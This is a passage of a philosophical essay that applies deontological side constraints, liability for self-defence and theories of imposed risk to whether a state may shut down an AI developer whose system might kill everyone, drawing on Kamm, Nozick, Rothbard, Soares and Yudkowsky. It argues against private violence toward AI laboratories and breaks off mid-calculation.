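Frances Kamm appeals to the status of persons to deny that the state may violate one person's rights to prevent more violations. Kamm (1992), in *Non-consequentialism, the person as an end-in-itself, and the significance of status*, links restrictions on harming some people to aid others with the idea that a person is an end in herself. If morality permitted the state to jail an innocent person whenever this prevented enough violations, then everyone, including the people saved, would be someone whom the state may jail if the numbers are right. This would be true even if no official ever used the permission. The philosopher Richardson quotes Kamm's explanation that "the permission, not any actual violation of persons" would make everyone less inviolable.

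If morality forbids jailing the engineer, a lawless minister who jails him anyway wrongs him but does not lower his status. Jailing him to save others would not raise their status either. The state can't increase inviolability, understood as this status, by reducing the number of violations, so maximising rationality does not apply to it. A morality without constraints might save more lives, but people would live with what Kamm, quoted by Bruns, calls "a less sublime and elevated conception" of themselves.

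One might reply that we should accept a less elevated conception of ourselves if it keeps us alive. Bruns takes this reply seriously and treats it as a second half of the paradox of deontology. A defender who names something that matters other than the number of violations must still explain how it can be appropriate to care about that thing when so many people are about to suffer. The objection is sharper against Kamm. A constraint makes people more inviolable but less "saveable", because it rules out some ways of rescuing them. It isn't obvious that a being whom nobody may sacrifice has a higher status than one whom others must do more to save.

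Arguing from the value of a status to the conclusion that people have it is also suspect. Lippert-Rasmussen calls such arguments "the-best-is-the-actual-arguments". It might be splendid to be inviolable or immortal, but that does not mean people are. According to Lippert-Rasmussen, Kamm says that if people are inviolable, the world is in a sense better because the creatures in it are more important. But if the minister respects the engineer and the firm then kills everyone, the world will have no such creatures in it.

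Kamm could reply that the dead had their status to the end, and that the firm wronged them more gravely because of it. This is fair, but it gives up the claim that the status makes for a better world. The defender must then say that people simply have the status, and anyone who doubts that there are constraints will doubt this too. Bruns, who builds on Kamm's account, says he does not hope to convince a radical utilitarian and wants mainly to show that belief in constraints is coherent, which Kamm's account probably does show.

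However, if the engineer's status is what forbids jailing him, then everyone seems to have a reason to oppose it, not only the minister who would sign the order. This has uncomfortable implications for onlookers. Bruns discusses a proposal by Tom Dougherty that a bystander who could stop someone from killing one person to save several ought to do so, even though more people will then die. By the same reasoning, a citizen who could smuggle the engineer out of prison ought to do so and ought to hope she succeeds, although everyone will die if she does.

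Many people who would not jail the engineer themselves would think this goes too far. The online essay *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it* distinguishes "robust" deontology, on which onlookers should oppose such a violation, from "quiet" deontology, on which they may hope it happens even though the agent ought not to commit it. The quiet version is easier to believe when the alternative is extinction. But it fits poorly with democratic government, because voters who hope the minister will break the rule have little reason to elect one who will keep it.

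### The agent and the victim

Another way to deny (3) is to start from the person who acts. Bernard Williams wrote that each of us is "specially responsible for what he does" and less so for what other people do. On this account, the minister's first duty is to refrain from jailing innocent people. He may also have a reason to stop the firm from killing, but that comes second because the killings would be the firm's doing, not his.

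The usual objection is that this view makes morality self-absorbed. If a minister lets everyone die so that he will never have jailed an innocent man, he seems to care more about his own record than about anyone's life, including the engineer's. Bruns describes Ulrike Heuer's attempt to strengthen the agent's position by denying that anyone has a reason to prevent other people's violations as such. But Heuer accepts that there are reasons to protect people from what would happen to them. Here billions of people would die, so the minister still has a reason to act to protect each of them.

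Steuwer (2023), in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, tries to give the agent a central role in explaining constraints without making her self-absorbed. He focuses on the relation between an agent and her would-be victims. On this account, the minister's thought is closer to "I would be doing this to you" than to "I must not become a jailer". The minister refuses for the engineer's sake, not to protect his own moral record.

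This fits the idea that a right is a claim on somebody. The engineer can object to the minister that the minister would be locking him up, while the people in danger can make that kind of objection only to the firm. Their complaint against the state is that it failed to protect them. Of the defences that deny (3), Steuwer's seems the most suitable for a state, because it explains why the government that would imprison the engineer owes him something in particular. It still has to explain why his one complaint should prevail over several billion complaints of the other kind, and the difference in kind does not settle that.

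### Preventing one's own violations

Kamm describes a case in which the violations you could prevent are your own rather than someone else's. You have planted a bomb that will kill five strangers. You now regret it, but the only way to stop the explosion is to push a sixth stranger onto the bomb. Most people who believe in constraints think you may not push him.

A defence of constraints that starts from the agent has trouble with the case where you will have killed either one person or five. If your main responsibility is for what you do, it seems you should kill the one. Heuer accepts that conclusion and says that such an agent may be allowed to take the numbers into account. Lippert-Rasmussen takes the opposite verdict, that you should not kill the one, as evidence for his own view. If constraints forbid you to harm one innocent person even to reduce the number you harm yourself, they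 do not give you the goal of harming as few people as possible.

Much of the discussion of constraints has assumed that they are agent-relative. *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* (Johnson 2019) considers a case this assumption can't resolve, because all the killings are the agent's own. A common response makes constraints relative to a time as well as to an agent, so that they tell you what you may not do *now*. If you wrongly set a bomb this morning and can prevent the deaths it would cause only by pushing someone to their death, your present duty is still not to push. This is the verdict most defenders of constraints want, but it strengthens the charge of self-absorption, since the agent now seems to care only about whether he is doing wrong at present.

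Hammerton (2017), in *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, argues that trouble of this sort is hard for deontologists to avoid. Depending on the form they give to constraints, their theory either is a kind of consequentialism with agent-relative goals, gives no guidance in cases where common sense does, or includes an implausible principle against adding up harms. Consider a driver whose brakes have failed and who can steer only towards one person or towards five. Most people think he should steer towards the one. A flat rule against killing doesn't imply this. A rule to kill as few people as possible does, but it turns the constraint into a goal and would presumably require you to push the stranger onto the bomb.

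Cote (2021), in *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations*, argues that people have a duty to violate rights when doing so would keep them from later violating a greater number of rights that are at least as stringent. Cote derives this duty from widely accepted requirements of consistency in choice.

Consistency has an obvious appeal. Suppose you know that if you don't violate one person's right on Monday, you will violate five people's rights on Tuesday. Over the two days, refusing on Monday means choosing a plan in which you commit five violations over a plan in which you commit one. If you would reject the plan with five violations as a whole, it seems odd to accept each step of it.

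One reply is that you could refrain from violating anyone's rights on Tuesday, so predicting that you won't is a weak excuse for violating someone's rights on Monday. The argument is stronger if you can't prevent Tuesday's violations, but then you are more like the man who has already set the bomb.

On Kamm's account, unlike Cote's, you may not push the sixth stranger even to prevent killings that would be your own, because his inviolability does not depend on who set the bomb or when. Steuwer also says that his relational account can explain why people may not minimise their own violations. Both accounts have this advantage over one that begins with the agent's responsibility for his own conduct.

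A further consideration on their side is that the guilt of the man who set the bomb doesn't increase what he may take from the sixth stranger, who had nothing to do with it. He does owe more than a bystander because he put others in danger, and he may have to throw himself on the bomb.

### When the state is the developer

The same problem arises if the dangerous system belongs to the government. Suppose a state runs the system in a public laboratory, and running it would violate people's rights. The minister can no longer say that the firm would be doing the killing, because if everyone dies, the state will have killed them.

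In the simplest version, this makes the side-constraint view more demanding. Side constraints alone don't require a state to stop a private killer, but they forbid the state itself to kill. The government must therefore shut down its own project and may not weigh the project's expected benefits against this duty. It can comply without violating anyone's rights by withdrawing the money, switching off the machines and paying whatever it owes on broken contracts.

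A state that funds a firm's system or buys it is in an intermediate position. Someone who hires a killer shares responsibility for the death, and in much the same way, so does a ministry that pays a firm to build a system it knows to be deadly. A ministry that only buys accounting software from the firm contributes much less to the danger. In either case, the state can usually stop contributing without wronging anyone, and the more it has contributed, the less it can rely on the distinction between what it does and what others do.

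The paradox returns if the state can't simply stop. Perhaps an earlier government started the project, the staff no longer obey orders, and only jailing an innocent colleague would frighten them into stopping. If Cote's argument extends to states, the government might then have a duty to jail him, because the right not to be killed is at least as stringent as an innocent person's right not to be jailed, and the state would otherwise violate the right not to be killed billions of times.

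It is not clear that Cote's argument extends this far, because it is about individuals, and consistency over time is a requirement on a single agent. A new cabinet may say that it did not start the project and need not act consistently with its predecessors. This is not a very good excuse, because states pay their predecessors' debts and keep their treaties. It would be inconsistent for a government to collect debts owed to earlier governments but disown the danger they created. It is also unclear whether Cote's duty applies if the state switched the system on last year and can't switch it off. The duty concerns violations the agent would commit later, and here the wrongful act is in the past, even though the deaths are still to come.

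The better reason for resisting the extension is that it would let a government gain power over an innocent man through its own wrongdoing. The government could jail the engineer if it had created the danger itself, but not if it had merely watched a private firm endanger everyone. Like the man with the bomb, a government that created the danger should have to make greater sacrifices of its own, such as giving up money, secrets or a military advantage. It may also have to compensate the people it put at risk, but these duties don't give it a stronger claim on the engineer.

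Those who explain constraints only by the agent's responsibility for his own acts will find this hard to defend. For them, the engineer's imprisonment was worse than the deaths because it would be the state's doing, and now the deaths would be too. Kamm and Steuwer can defend it more easily, because they start from what the state owes the engineer.

### What the constraint forbids

A state bound by side constraints may not use the scapegoat, even if parliament has replaced the minister's choice with a public lottery. A defender may add that constraints give way when respecting them would be catastrophic, but this addition to the view needs its own argument.

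The view treats the single order and the general ban differently, because it forbids only acts that violate rights. Kamm (2024) describes the relevant constraint as one on harming *nonthreatening* people to produce greater goods. The one dangerous firm, however, threatens everybody. If stopping it violates no right, the state may do so without showing that prevention outweighs anything, and a believer in side constraints can support the order as readily as someone who wants to minimise violations.

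The nine harmless firms in the general ban threaten nobody, so they look more like the engineer. But the ban violates their rights only if they have a right to run such systems while officials can't tell which one is deadly, and accepting side constraints doesn't settle whether they have that right. Even the principle that the state may not harm some people to help others more is open to dispute. Kamm (2016), in *The Trolley Problem and Aggression*, examines Guido Pincione's suggestion that if a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, this may undermine the use of that principle to defend libertarianism against redistributive taxes. If he is right, a libertarian can't reject the ban merely by pointing out that it makes nine firms worse off for the sake of everyone else. She has to show that closing them is more like jailing the engineer than like turning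 the trolley.

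## The view that stopping a dangerous developer violates no right

Almost everyone who believes in side constraints thinks you may push away a man who is strangling you, even though the push interferes with his body. They think he has no right against being pushed. If a developer who is about to kill everyone is in the same position, stopping him violates none of his rights, so the state does not have to weigh his rights against other people's.

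The argument has five steps:

(1) Everyone has a right not to be killed, and nobody has a right to put other people's lives in serious danger without their consent.

(2) The developer is about to run a system that will kill everyone, and they have not consented.

(3) Someone who is about to do this has no claim against force that is necessary and proportionate for stopping him.

(4) An order to stop, with the usual means of enforcement behind it, is necessary and proportionate.

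(5) So the order violates no right of the developer's.

Risk complicates step (1). People endanger one another whenever they drive, and whether a mere risk of killing violates anyone's right is a separate question. That question doesn't arise in the case of the single order, where the firm's system will certainly kill everyone.

If the argument works, the state violates no right by stopping the firm, so the paradox of deontology does not arise. The state also does not need a clause that lets it override rights in a catastrophe, because the same argument would allow it to stop the firm from killing a single person. The argument does not justify jailing the innocent engineer, because the engineer threatens nobody.

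This view also avoids the problem of where the state's permission comes from. Nozick held that a group may do only what its members may do, but he also thought that anyone may help an unwilling victim whose rights are under threat. Officials who stop the firm therefore need no special moral status. They are also defending themselves, since extinction would kill them too.

### Who is liable to be stopped

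The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) distinguishes two ways of justifying harm to someone who has not agreed to it. One is that the harm is the lesser evil. A bystander who turns a runaway trolley away from five people, killing a workman, overrides the workman's right not to be killed. The good achieved must be much greater than the harm, and most people think that somebody owes the workman's family compensation. The other justification is that the person is *liable* to the harm, meaning that he has no right against it in the circumstances. If a man attacks you out of jealousy and you injure him to save your life, you do not wrong him. He is not owed compensation, and he cannot justify hitting back as self-defence.

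The argument needs the second kind of justification. If the order were justified only as the lesser evil, it would infringe the developer's rights for the sake of everyone else, and a strict believer in side constraints would object to it.

Whether compensation is owed is a rough test of which kind it is. Nozick asks whether he must compensate a man whom he stops, in self-defence, from playing Russian roulette on him. He also asks whether people living near a factory must compensate the manufacturer if they forbid him to use an efficient but very risky process. "Surely not," he answers. He does think people should compensate an epileptic whom they forbid to drive, because driving is part of almost everyone's life and he is badly disadvantaged without it. The manufacturer has lost only his most profitable option. A firm that may sell any software except a model that would kill everyone seems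 much closer to the manufacturer than to the epileptic.

Nozick's examples don't settle what makes a person liable, however, and philosophers disagree about this. It matters because the developer may be perfectly sincere. Suppose he has tested his system as carefully as anyone knows how and believes that it is safe. The main accounts treat him differently:

- On the culpability account, people are liable only for threats they are to blame for. If the developer really is blameless, he is not liable.
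- On the causal account, which the encyclopedia associates mainly with Thomson, it is enough that he will otherwise violate someone's right. He is liable however innocent he is.
- On the responsibility account, he is liable if he is of sound mind, in control of what he does and aware that it is dangerous. He need not be to blame.

Jeff McMahan, who defends the responsibility account, applies it to a careful driver who loses control of a well-maintained car. She chose to drive knowing that it carries some risk, so McMahan thinks that if either she or the pedestrian she is about to hit must die, it is fairer that she does. By contrast, a man is not liable when he makes a call on his phone, which a terrorist has secretly wired to a bomb, because he had no reason to suspect anything. A developer who has heard serious warnings about his own system resembles the driver more than the caller.

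Critics say that bad luck after taking a small and reasonable risk is not enough to justify killing the driver. Jonathan Quong adds that careful driving benefits people so much overall that nobody has a right that others refrain from it, so the driver does not threaten anyone's rights. A developer could say the same about careful AI research. But this is a defense of the practice in general, and it's hard to see how the benefits of a practice could remove everyone's right not to be killed by a particular instance of it that will leave no one alive to enjoy those benefits.

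These disputes are mostly about when you may *kill* a person who threatens you without being at fault. A shutdown order imposes much less on a developer. A sleepwalker who is about to open the gas taps in a crowded house is blameless, but he still seems to have no claim against your moving his hand off the tap. So the argument probably covers the sincere developer, at least as far as the order itself goes. A strict defender of the culpability account will disagree, and will have to say that the state infringes the developer's rights for a good reason and may owe him something for it.

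The firm's suppliers raise a similar question. The encyclopedia describes a case in which Annabel makes arrows, Annika dips them in poison and Andy shoots them at a victim. It seems odd that the victim may not defend herself against Annabel and Annika if that is the only way to survive, though some philosophers hold that only Andy is liable to be killed. A company that keeps delivering chips to the dangerous firm, knowing what they are for, is in Annabel's position, so the state could order it to stop without violating its rights either.

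### Threat, necessity and proportion

Using force against a liable person is permissible only if it also meets conditions of timing, necessity and proportion.

The law normally allows self-defence only against an *imminent* attack, but a firm may spend months preparing the run that will kill everyone. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019) argues for dropping this requirement. If force is the only way to prevent an unlawful attack, making the victim wait takes away his only defence. A reader of a libertarian argument about AI gave the example of a neighbour, Bob, who stacks dynamite against your house, on his own side of the boundary, and insists that it is there because it looks good. You don't have to wait for him to light the fuse before you defend yourself.

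An imminence rule makes more sense for private people than for the state. If an attack is a month away, the victim can go to the police, so he doesn't need to use force yet. That reason for waiting doesn't apply to the police, who can't refer him to themselves.

Acting early does make mistakes more likely. Alexander (2011), in *Self-Defense*, points out that all self-defence is pre-emptive, since the defender acts before the attack he fears. He complains that almost nobody in a very large literature asks how probable the attack must be. In the single order, the attack is certain by stipulation. No real government will have that certainty, so one that acts on the argument has to decide how much evidence is enough.

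Closing the firm is unnecessary if a safety inspection or a design change would remove the danger. But the state need not try a gentler measure first if it would probably fail. The encyclopedia gives the example of a defender who can kill an attacker, with a 90 per cent chance of saving the victim, or break his arm, with a 10 per cent chance. Killing still counts as necessary, but perhaps not if breaking his arm would work 70 per cent of the time. When everyone's life is at stake, even a small difference in reliability will favour the firmer measure, so the necessity condition restrains a government less than one might expect. It still rules out a harsher measure that is no more reliable than a gentler one. For example, the state may not arrest the staff if cutting off power to the computers is as sure to work.

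The public also doesn't have to pay the firm to stop, even though a payment would spare its owners a loss. On a common view of necessity, harm to a liable person counts for less than harm to an innocent one. If you can save yourself from an attacker either by breaking his leg or by jumping off a ledge and breaking your own arm, you may break his leg. Nozick's remarks on exchange suggest the same conclusion. Buying bread from you leaves me better off than if you didn't exist, but paying you not to harm me doesn't.

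Proportionality is the easiest condition to meet, because losing a product, or even a company, is a small harm compared with the death of everyone. The condition rules out, for example, killing someone to stop her from slapping you, even if nothing else would stop her. The size of the firm makes little difference. Kamm, whom the encyclopedia quotes, thinks that a defender should compare the harm each wrongdoer threatens with the harm the defence would do to that wrongdoer, taking them one at a time. If it is proportionate to stop one programmer from running the system, it does not become disproportionate because a thousand colleagues are helping him.

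Harms to people who aren't liable are subject to a stricter limit. If the state had to destroy the building and the blast would kill a family next door, killing them would need a lesser-evil justification, which the argument from liability doesn't provide. The single order burdens only the firm, so it meets every condition, provided that the state tries milder ways of enforcing it wherever they would work.

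### Apocalypse insurance

A libertarian might still prefer to charge the developer for the danger and let him decide whether to continue. Nate Soares, who had spent years on technical AI safety research, proposed such a scheme in November 2023 and called it apocalypse insurance. He was responding to the claim that nobody can consistently favour both free markets and a shutdown of AI.

Soares begins with the old saying that your right to swing your fist ends at my nose. A libertarian can object to being punched without making an exception to his principles. Soares then imagines a neighbour whose factory spreads lead dust that endangers your child. Many libertarians would let the factory run if its owner paid for the damage, and if the damages were high enough, he would soon look for a substitute for lead.

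This fails if the owner can cause more damage than he can pay for, which is why people buy insurance. Suppose that each of a hundred people has a 1 per cent chance of causing damage worth ten times what he owns. On average one of them will, and the group can cover the damage if each person contributes a tenth of his wealth. A person who takes such a risk without insurance keeps any gains but leaves his victims with the losses. Soares regards this as a form of theft, and thinks AI companies are committing it against everyone alive.

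Nozick was less sure about uncovered risks. He saw that a society could not be very free if it banned them all, since so many ordinary actions put others at some risk. But he also asked why some people should have to bear the burdens of other people's freedom.

Ordinary liability insurance would be useless against extinction. An insurer could sell it for almost nothing, because if the disaster happened nobody would be left to make a claim. Soares therefore wants the money to go to the people at risk in advance, as the price of their accepting the danger. (Some readers objected that this isn't insurance at all, which is true but doesn't affect the argument.)

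Nozick considered a way to compensate people for a risk of death. Whoever imposed the risk would have to pay the victim's estate if the victim died. While alive, the victim could sell the right to that payment to a company that bought many such rights, and so have some money to enjoy. This might work for a factory, but it can't work for extinction, because the payment would fall due only when there was no estate to receive it and no company to collect it. Compensation for a risk of extinction would therefore have to be paid in advance.

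One reader worked out what a developer might owe. He took a forecast by a group of people with good records at prediction, who put the risk of an AI apocalypse before 2100 at 0.38 per cent. He valued the world at 20 years of its economic output and spread the payments over 77 equal yearly instalments. With world output at roughly $100 trillion a year, this gives

0.0038 × 20 × $100 trillion ÷ 77 ≈ $99 billion a year.

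Divided among eight billion people, that comes to about $12 each a year, or $950 over the whole period. In return, each person accepts a 1 in 263 chance that AI kills them and everyone they know. The reader himself said that the figure was far too low because it leaves out the value of human life. If we add an invented $1 million for each person, the bill rises to about $490 billion a year. If we instead keep his valuation of the world but put the risk at 10 per cent, it rises to $2.6 trillion a year.

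The same calculation gives odd results for very small risks. Anyone whose activities had a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year. The reader wondered whether this was absurd or whether he had poor intuitions about how large such a chance is. Soares had also suggested that a company might pay partly in shares of the value it hoped to create, though he doubted that the future was entirely the company's to give away. The reader noticed that a firm planning to keep a tenth of the universe could exploit this by offering to keep only 9 per cent. On paper, the offer would be worth far more than $99 billion a year, but the firm would carry on exactly as before.

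A harder problem is that there may be no price everyone would accept. Another reader said that he would take a 16 per cent chance of death for $1 million, but not for any sum if he already had $50 million. Since the developer endangers everybody, one rich person who refused to sell could stop the project. Soares could welcome this result, because the developer would not have everyone's consent. But the same principle would let one householder who refused to sell ground every aeroplane that might crash into his house. If the state prevents this by fixing the price, it forces people to sell, so the scheme loses the voluntary consent that made it attractive to libertarians.

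Officials would also gain wide discretion. They would be charging people for harm that was expected but had not happened, and they could ruin a firm by choosing a probability estimate of 10 per cent over one of 0.38 per cent. A libertarian who wants the law to punish only a short list of clearly defined harms has good reason to worry, since almost any activity has some effect that somebody could call a harm to others. A shutdown order also requires a judgment about danger, but a court can more easily review a finding that a system is deadly than a choice between two small probabilities.

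Soares doubted that the world could run such a scheme, but he still called for a global shutdown of AI enforced by states. He would have preferred something less coercive, such as a general agreement not to trade with companies that refuse to pay for the risks they impose, and he turned to governments as a last resort. His argument is most useful as a reply to the developer who says that a shutdown takes away his freedom. The developer has neither asked for other people's consent nor offered to pay for it, so he has little to complain about, but that doesn't by itself show that a shutdown is the right remedy.

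### Why the argument does not license private force

If all of us may defend a victim, the argument seems to permit too much. A private citizen who believes that a laboratory is about to kill everyone could apparently use the same five steps to justify attacking it. Most people who accept the argument for state action would be appalled by such an attack, so they need to explain where the citizen goes wrong.

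One reason a private citizen may not close a laboratory himself is that he doesn't know enough about it. Nozick proposes an epistemic principle of border crossing. In the version he relies on, if you know that an act would violate someone's rights unless some condition holds, you may not do it unless you have made sure that the condition holds, from the best position you could feasibly be in to find out. Closing a laboratory violates its owners' rights unless the laboratory is dangerous. An inspector who can examine the system, question the staff and hear the firm's reply is in a far better position to judge the danger than a citizen who has read alarming things about it.

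The principle applies even to a citizen who happens to be right. In Nozick's main example, someone punishes a guilty man after judging his guilt by an unreliable method. Nozick suggests that the punisher may violate no right of the guilty man but still acts wrongly, because he was in no position to know. An engineer inside the firm may know more than any inspector, but she can give the inspectors her evidence, and then the public authority knows it too.

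Nozick also thinks that people have a right to see that the procedure used on them is reliable and fair, and that they may resist until someone shows them this. He was writing about punishment, but the point carries over to a shutdown. The requirement applies to the state as well as to private citizens, so a minister who closed a firm on a rumour, with secret evidence and no appeal, would have a weak claim to the firm's obedience. A private attacker can't meet the requirement. Nozick observes that when two groups each trust their own methods and think the other's dangerous, both conclude that they are entitled to fight. AI seems especially likely to produce such fights, because sincere and well-informed people disagree about how dangerous it is.

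A state that forbids private force may take on a duty to protect people, which side constraints alone do not give it. On Nozick's account, a protective agency that stops outsiders from enforcing their own rights against its clients must compensate them for leaving them defenceless, and the cheapest way is usually to protect them itself. By the same reasoning, a government that forbids citizens to use force against AI laboratories would have to protect them from the danger those laboratories pose.

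This step is open to dispute. Varden (2009), in *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist*, argues that compensation can't remedy infringements of procedural rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* raises a different problem. If unreliable enforcement violates the rights of the person it is used on, it seems that others may suppress it without owing the enforcer anything. A government would then need another reason to protect the citizens it has disarmed, though finding one would not be hard.

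In April 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky gave two further reasons for relying on law in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which he wrote after someone threw a petrol bomb at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The first is that people can avoid lawful force by obeying the law, because in a state that works well, such force comes from a few known sources and follows rules they can learn. Yudkowsky admits that these rules can still be very unjust, as when a peasant has to hand over two thirds of his harvest, but even that peasant knows how to avoid getting hurt. Yudkowsky argues that Altman should likewise have to fear only the law, with an added rule that nobody may build a superintelligence.

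His second reason is that unlawful violence, besides being wrong, could not prevent extinction. If somebody attacked one company, its competitors would buy the chips it would have used. If the researcher who was about to make the next advance died, somebody else would make a different one a few months later. Stopping 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of humanity. He compares such violence to killing puppies because your child has cancer, which would not cure the child however sure you were of the diagnosis. He also cites statistics showing that non-violent movements succeed more often. Some readers disputed these, arguing that movements that win by violence tend to hide the fact afterwards, but his point about chips and competitors does not depend on the statistics.

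An attack of this kind fails the necessity condition for defensive force, since force that can't avert a threat isn't necessary for averting it. Some philosophers make an exception for a man surrounded by killers with no hope of rescue, who may shoot at them for the sake of his honour even though he will die anyway. But people who can still testify, campaign and vote are not in his position.

One reader accepted that predictable force is better than vigilantism but denied that this distinguishes states from everyone else. He argued that Parliament's force against Charles I was legitimate because it upheld rules that the king was breaking. This seems right about capricious governments, and it means a state can't make its force lawful in Yudkowsky's sense just by being a state. The argument doesn't support a lone attacker, whose victims have no published rule to follow and no court to appeal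 to.

The point about futility also applies to the single order. If other companies would take over the work, a government that stops one firm only delays the disaster, and its order is no more use than the citizen's attack. The test case assumes that one order is enough. Yudkowsky thinks that in reality only a worldwide rule could work, because a superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people in every other country too. He therefore wants a treaty to gather the specialised chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. As a last resort, states would use conventional weapons to destroy a data centre that violated the treaty. The argument from defensive force can justify enforcing such a treaty against each developer who would otherwise kill everyone, but not yet against developers who wouldn't.

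## Whether building a system that might kill everyone violates rights

Real developers do not know that their systems will kill everyone. At most, they think this might happen, and the systems may turn out to be harmless. If giving people a small chance of death doesn't violate their rights, a state that stops a developer is not defending anyone's rights and may be violating his. Even if people do die, someone could argue that their deaths violate nobody's rights, because the system will have killed them, perhaps against the developer's instructions.

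### Risk before harm

Tort law makes people pay for wrongs they do to one another. According to Fennell's *Property and Half-Torts* (2007), many tort scholars split a tort into two parts, the risk and the harm. Suppose two men drive home drunk along the same road, and only one of them hits a child. Both took the risk, but it is harder to say whether the lucky driver violated the child's right.

He certainly acted wrongly, because people have to act on what they know at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a case in which a doctor, Jill, has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will very likely relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which. She ought to prescribe A, although she knows that one of the other two would do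 him more good. If she gives him B and he recovers, she has still treated him appallingly. But if she also violated his right, the patient must have had a claim not to be exposed to an even chance of death, as well as a claim not to be killed.

Most people would agree that a person has a claim against being exposed to a risk of death, unless he consented to it. *Imposed Risk Controversies* (1982) examines when someone has imposed a risk of injury on another person and when that person has accepted it. The answer is fairly easy when the risk is extinction. An AI firm's engineers may have accepted the danger, and perhaps its customers have too, but most of the people endangered have never dealt with the firm. It is harder to say how small a chance of death must be before nobody has a claim against it.

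### Waiting for an overt act

Murray Rothbard, an economist and a founder of anarcho-capitalism, gave the answer that most favours the developer. In Mises Daily's *The Right to Self-Defense*, an excerpt from his book *The Ethics of Liberty*, he allows violence only against an actual invasion of someone's person or property, or against a threat that is "palpable, immediate, and direct". He regards any remoter "risk" as an excuse for attacking people. Supporters of Prohibition, for example, argued that drinkers were more likely to commit crimes, so banning alcohol was self-defence. Rothbard thinks the same reasoning would let a state force everyone to take vitamins if a lack of them made people irritable and irritable people committed more crimes.

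Rothbard (1982), in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, considers the objection that it is dangerous to wait for an attacker to make the first move. He replies that the law can only shift risk from one person to another. If you have to wait until a man pulls out his gun, you are in more danger from him but less from nervous strangers, who are not allowed to shoot you for frowning at them. Rothbard also wants proof beyond reasonable doubt that the accused caused the harm, as directly as when "A hit B". Statistics are not enough, so a woman with lung cancer could not win a case against her husband by showing that smokers get the disease more often. If a court is unsure, he would have it do nothing, since he thinks it better to let an aggressor go than to coerce an innocent person.

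On this view, a state could not close a laboratory because of a forecast, however alarming. There is good reason to worry about restricting people because strangers are nervous. A government that may shut any business because of a theory about what might follow has few limits on its power, and such theories are easy to produce about AI.

But Rothbard's rule works only if people can still respond after the harm begins. He lets people take risks with others but holds them strictly liable for any harm that results, even from an honest mistake. In an American case of 1896, a shopkeeper facing a riot shot a plainclothes policeman who had come to help him. Rothbard thinks the shopkeeper should have to compensate the policeman, however reasonable his mistake was. After extinction, nobody would be left to fight back or sue, and the firm's owners would be dead too, so they could not be held liable.

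Moreover, the law can probably reduce risk, not only shift it. Rothbard says that risk is subjective, so nobody can add up one person's risk and another's. But nobody needs to add them up, because each person can compare two laws for herself. She may well conclude that she would be safer if nobody could run a system with a real chance of killing everyone. If everyone would reach the same conclusion, the law that forbids such systems reduces the danger for each of them, as the deal between the quality controllers did for each patient.

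### Fear and ordinary risks

Nozick was more willing than Rothbard to let people forbid risky acts. He asked why a society should ever forbid an act when it could allow the act and make the person pay for the damage. Part of his answer is that some acts frighten people even when they expect to be compensated. Someone who hears that a neighbour broke his arm in a fall and collected $2,000 may think the neighbour was lucky. But if a man tells him, "I may break your arm in the next month", and promises him $2,000 if it happens, he will probably spend the month afraid. Even an attacker who paid all his victims would leave many other people frightened and unpaid, so the public has a reason to forbid the attacks.

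This reason applies to AI only to the extent that people are afraid of it. Nozick notes that a risk may be too small to cause any fear. A risk that nobody has heard about also causes no fear, but a firm does not treat people better by keeping them ignorant. Nozick's partial reply is that people who know the law permits secret attacks will worry about attacks they haven't heard of. A public that suspects laboratories of hiding their worst test results might worry in the same way. Still, people fear some harmless things and ignore some deadly ones, so their fears can't determine what they have a right against.

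Nozick also considered a fixed limit. A risk might violate your right when the expected harm, meaning the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, reaches some value. But believers in natural rights think that stealing a penny from you violates your right, so the value can't be more than a penny's worth of harm. If we put an invented price of $1 million on your life, the limit for a risk of death is

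$0.01 ÷ $1,000,000 = 1 in 100 million.

A firm that gave you a 0.2 per cent chance of death would exceed the limit by a factor of 200,000. Many people who drive past you or keep a gas boiler next door would probably exceed it too. Nozick could not see how a theory of natural rights might set the limit anywhere else without being arbitrary.

Railton's *Locke, Stock, and Peril* (1985) turns this difficulty into an objection to natural-rights theories in the tradition of John Locke. People usually associate these theories with leaving businesses alone, but Railton argued that they have quite different implications for pollution. If nobody may cross your boundaries without your consent, nobody may put smoke in your lungs or expose you to the risk of it. A right that strict would forbid nearly everything people do. So it is not enough to object that AI companies never asked for your consent, because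 the neighbour with the boiler didn't ask for it either.

The legal philosopher Charles Fried, whom Nozick discusses, offers a better way to tell the laboratory from the boiler. Fried suggested that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death, such as those from driving, since each of them could then pursue his own aims without asking everyone's permission. Hardly anyone could make a similar trade with an AI company, because a few firms can impose a risk of killing everyone and the rest of us cannot impose one in return. People do get useful products from these firms, but accepting the risk in exchange for products is a different bargain, and nobody has asked them whether they would accept it.

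Fried's idea explains why the ordinary risks of life violate no rights, but not how large an unusual risk must be to violate them.

### Ten firms below the limit

A state might decide that a firm violates people's rights if it exposes them to more than a 1 per cent chance of death, and violates no right if the chance is smaller. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a problem for limits of this kind in 2006. Their paper, *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, concerns theories that forbid certain acts absolutely, such as intentionally killing an innocent person.

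In their example, a skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save them only by shooting him. You don't know whether he is doing it on purpose. If he isn't, he is innocent, and an absolutist who thinks only deliberate attackers are liable will say you may not shoot. But nobody is ever completely sure whether an attacker is innocent. So if even the slightest chance of innocence rules out shooting, nobody may ever shoot in defence of others, and if only certainty of innocence rules it out, the prohibition never applies. The natural compromise is that you may shoot if the chance that he is innocent falls below some level, say 5 per cent.

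Now suppose two skiers are on two slopes, and each has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. Shooting either one is permissible on its own, but shooting both seems to be forbidden, because the chance of killing at least one innocent person would then be 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8 per cent.

The limit on AI firms leads to the same trouble. Let ten firms each run a system with a 0.2 per cent chance of killing everyone, and let the risks be independent, so that what happens at one firm tells you nothing about the others. Every firm is well below the limit of 1 per cent. Together, however, they impose a risk of

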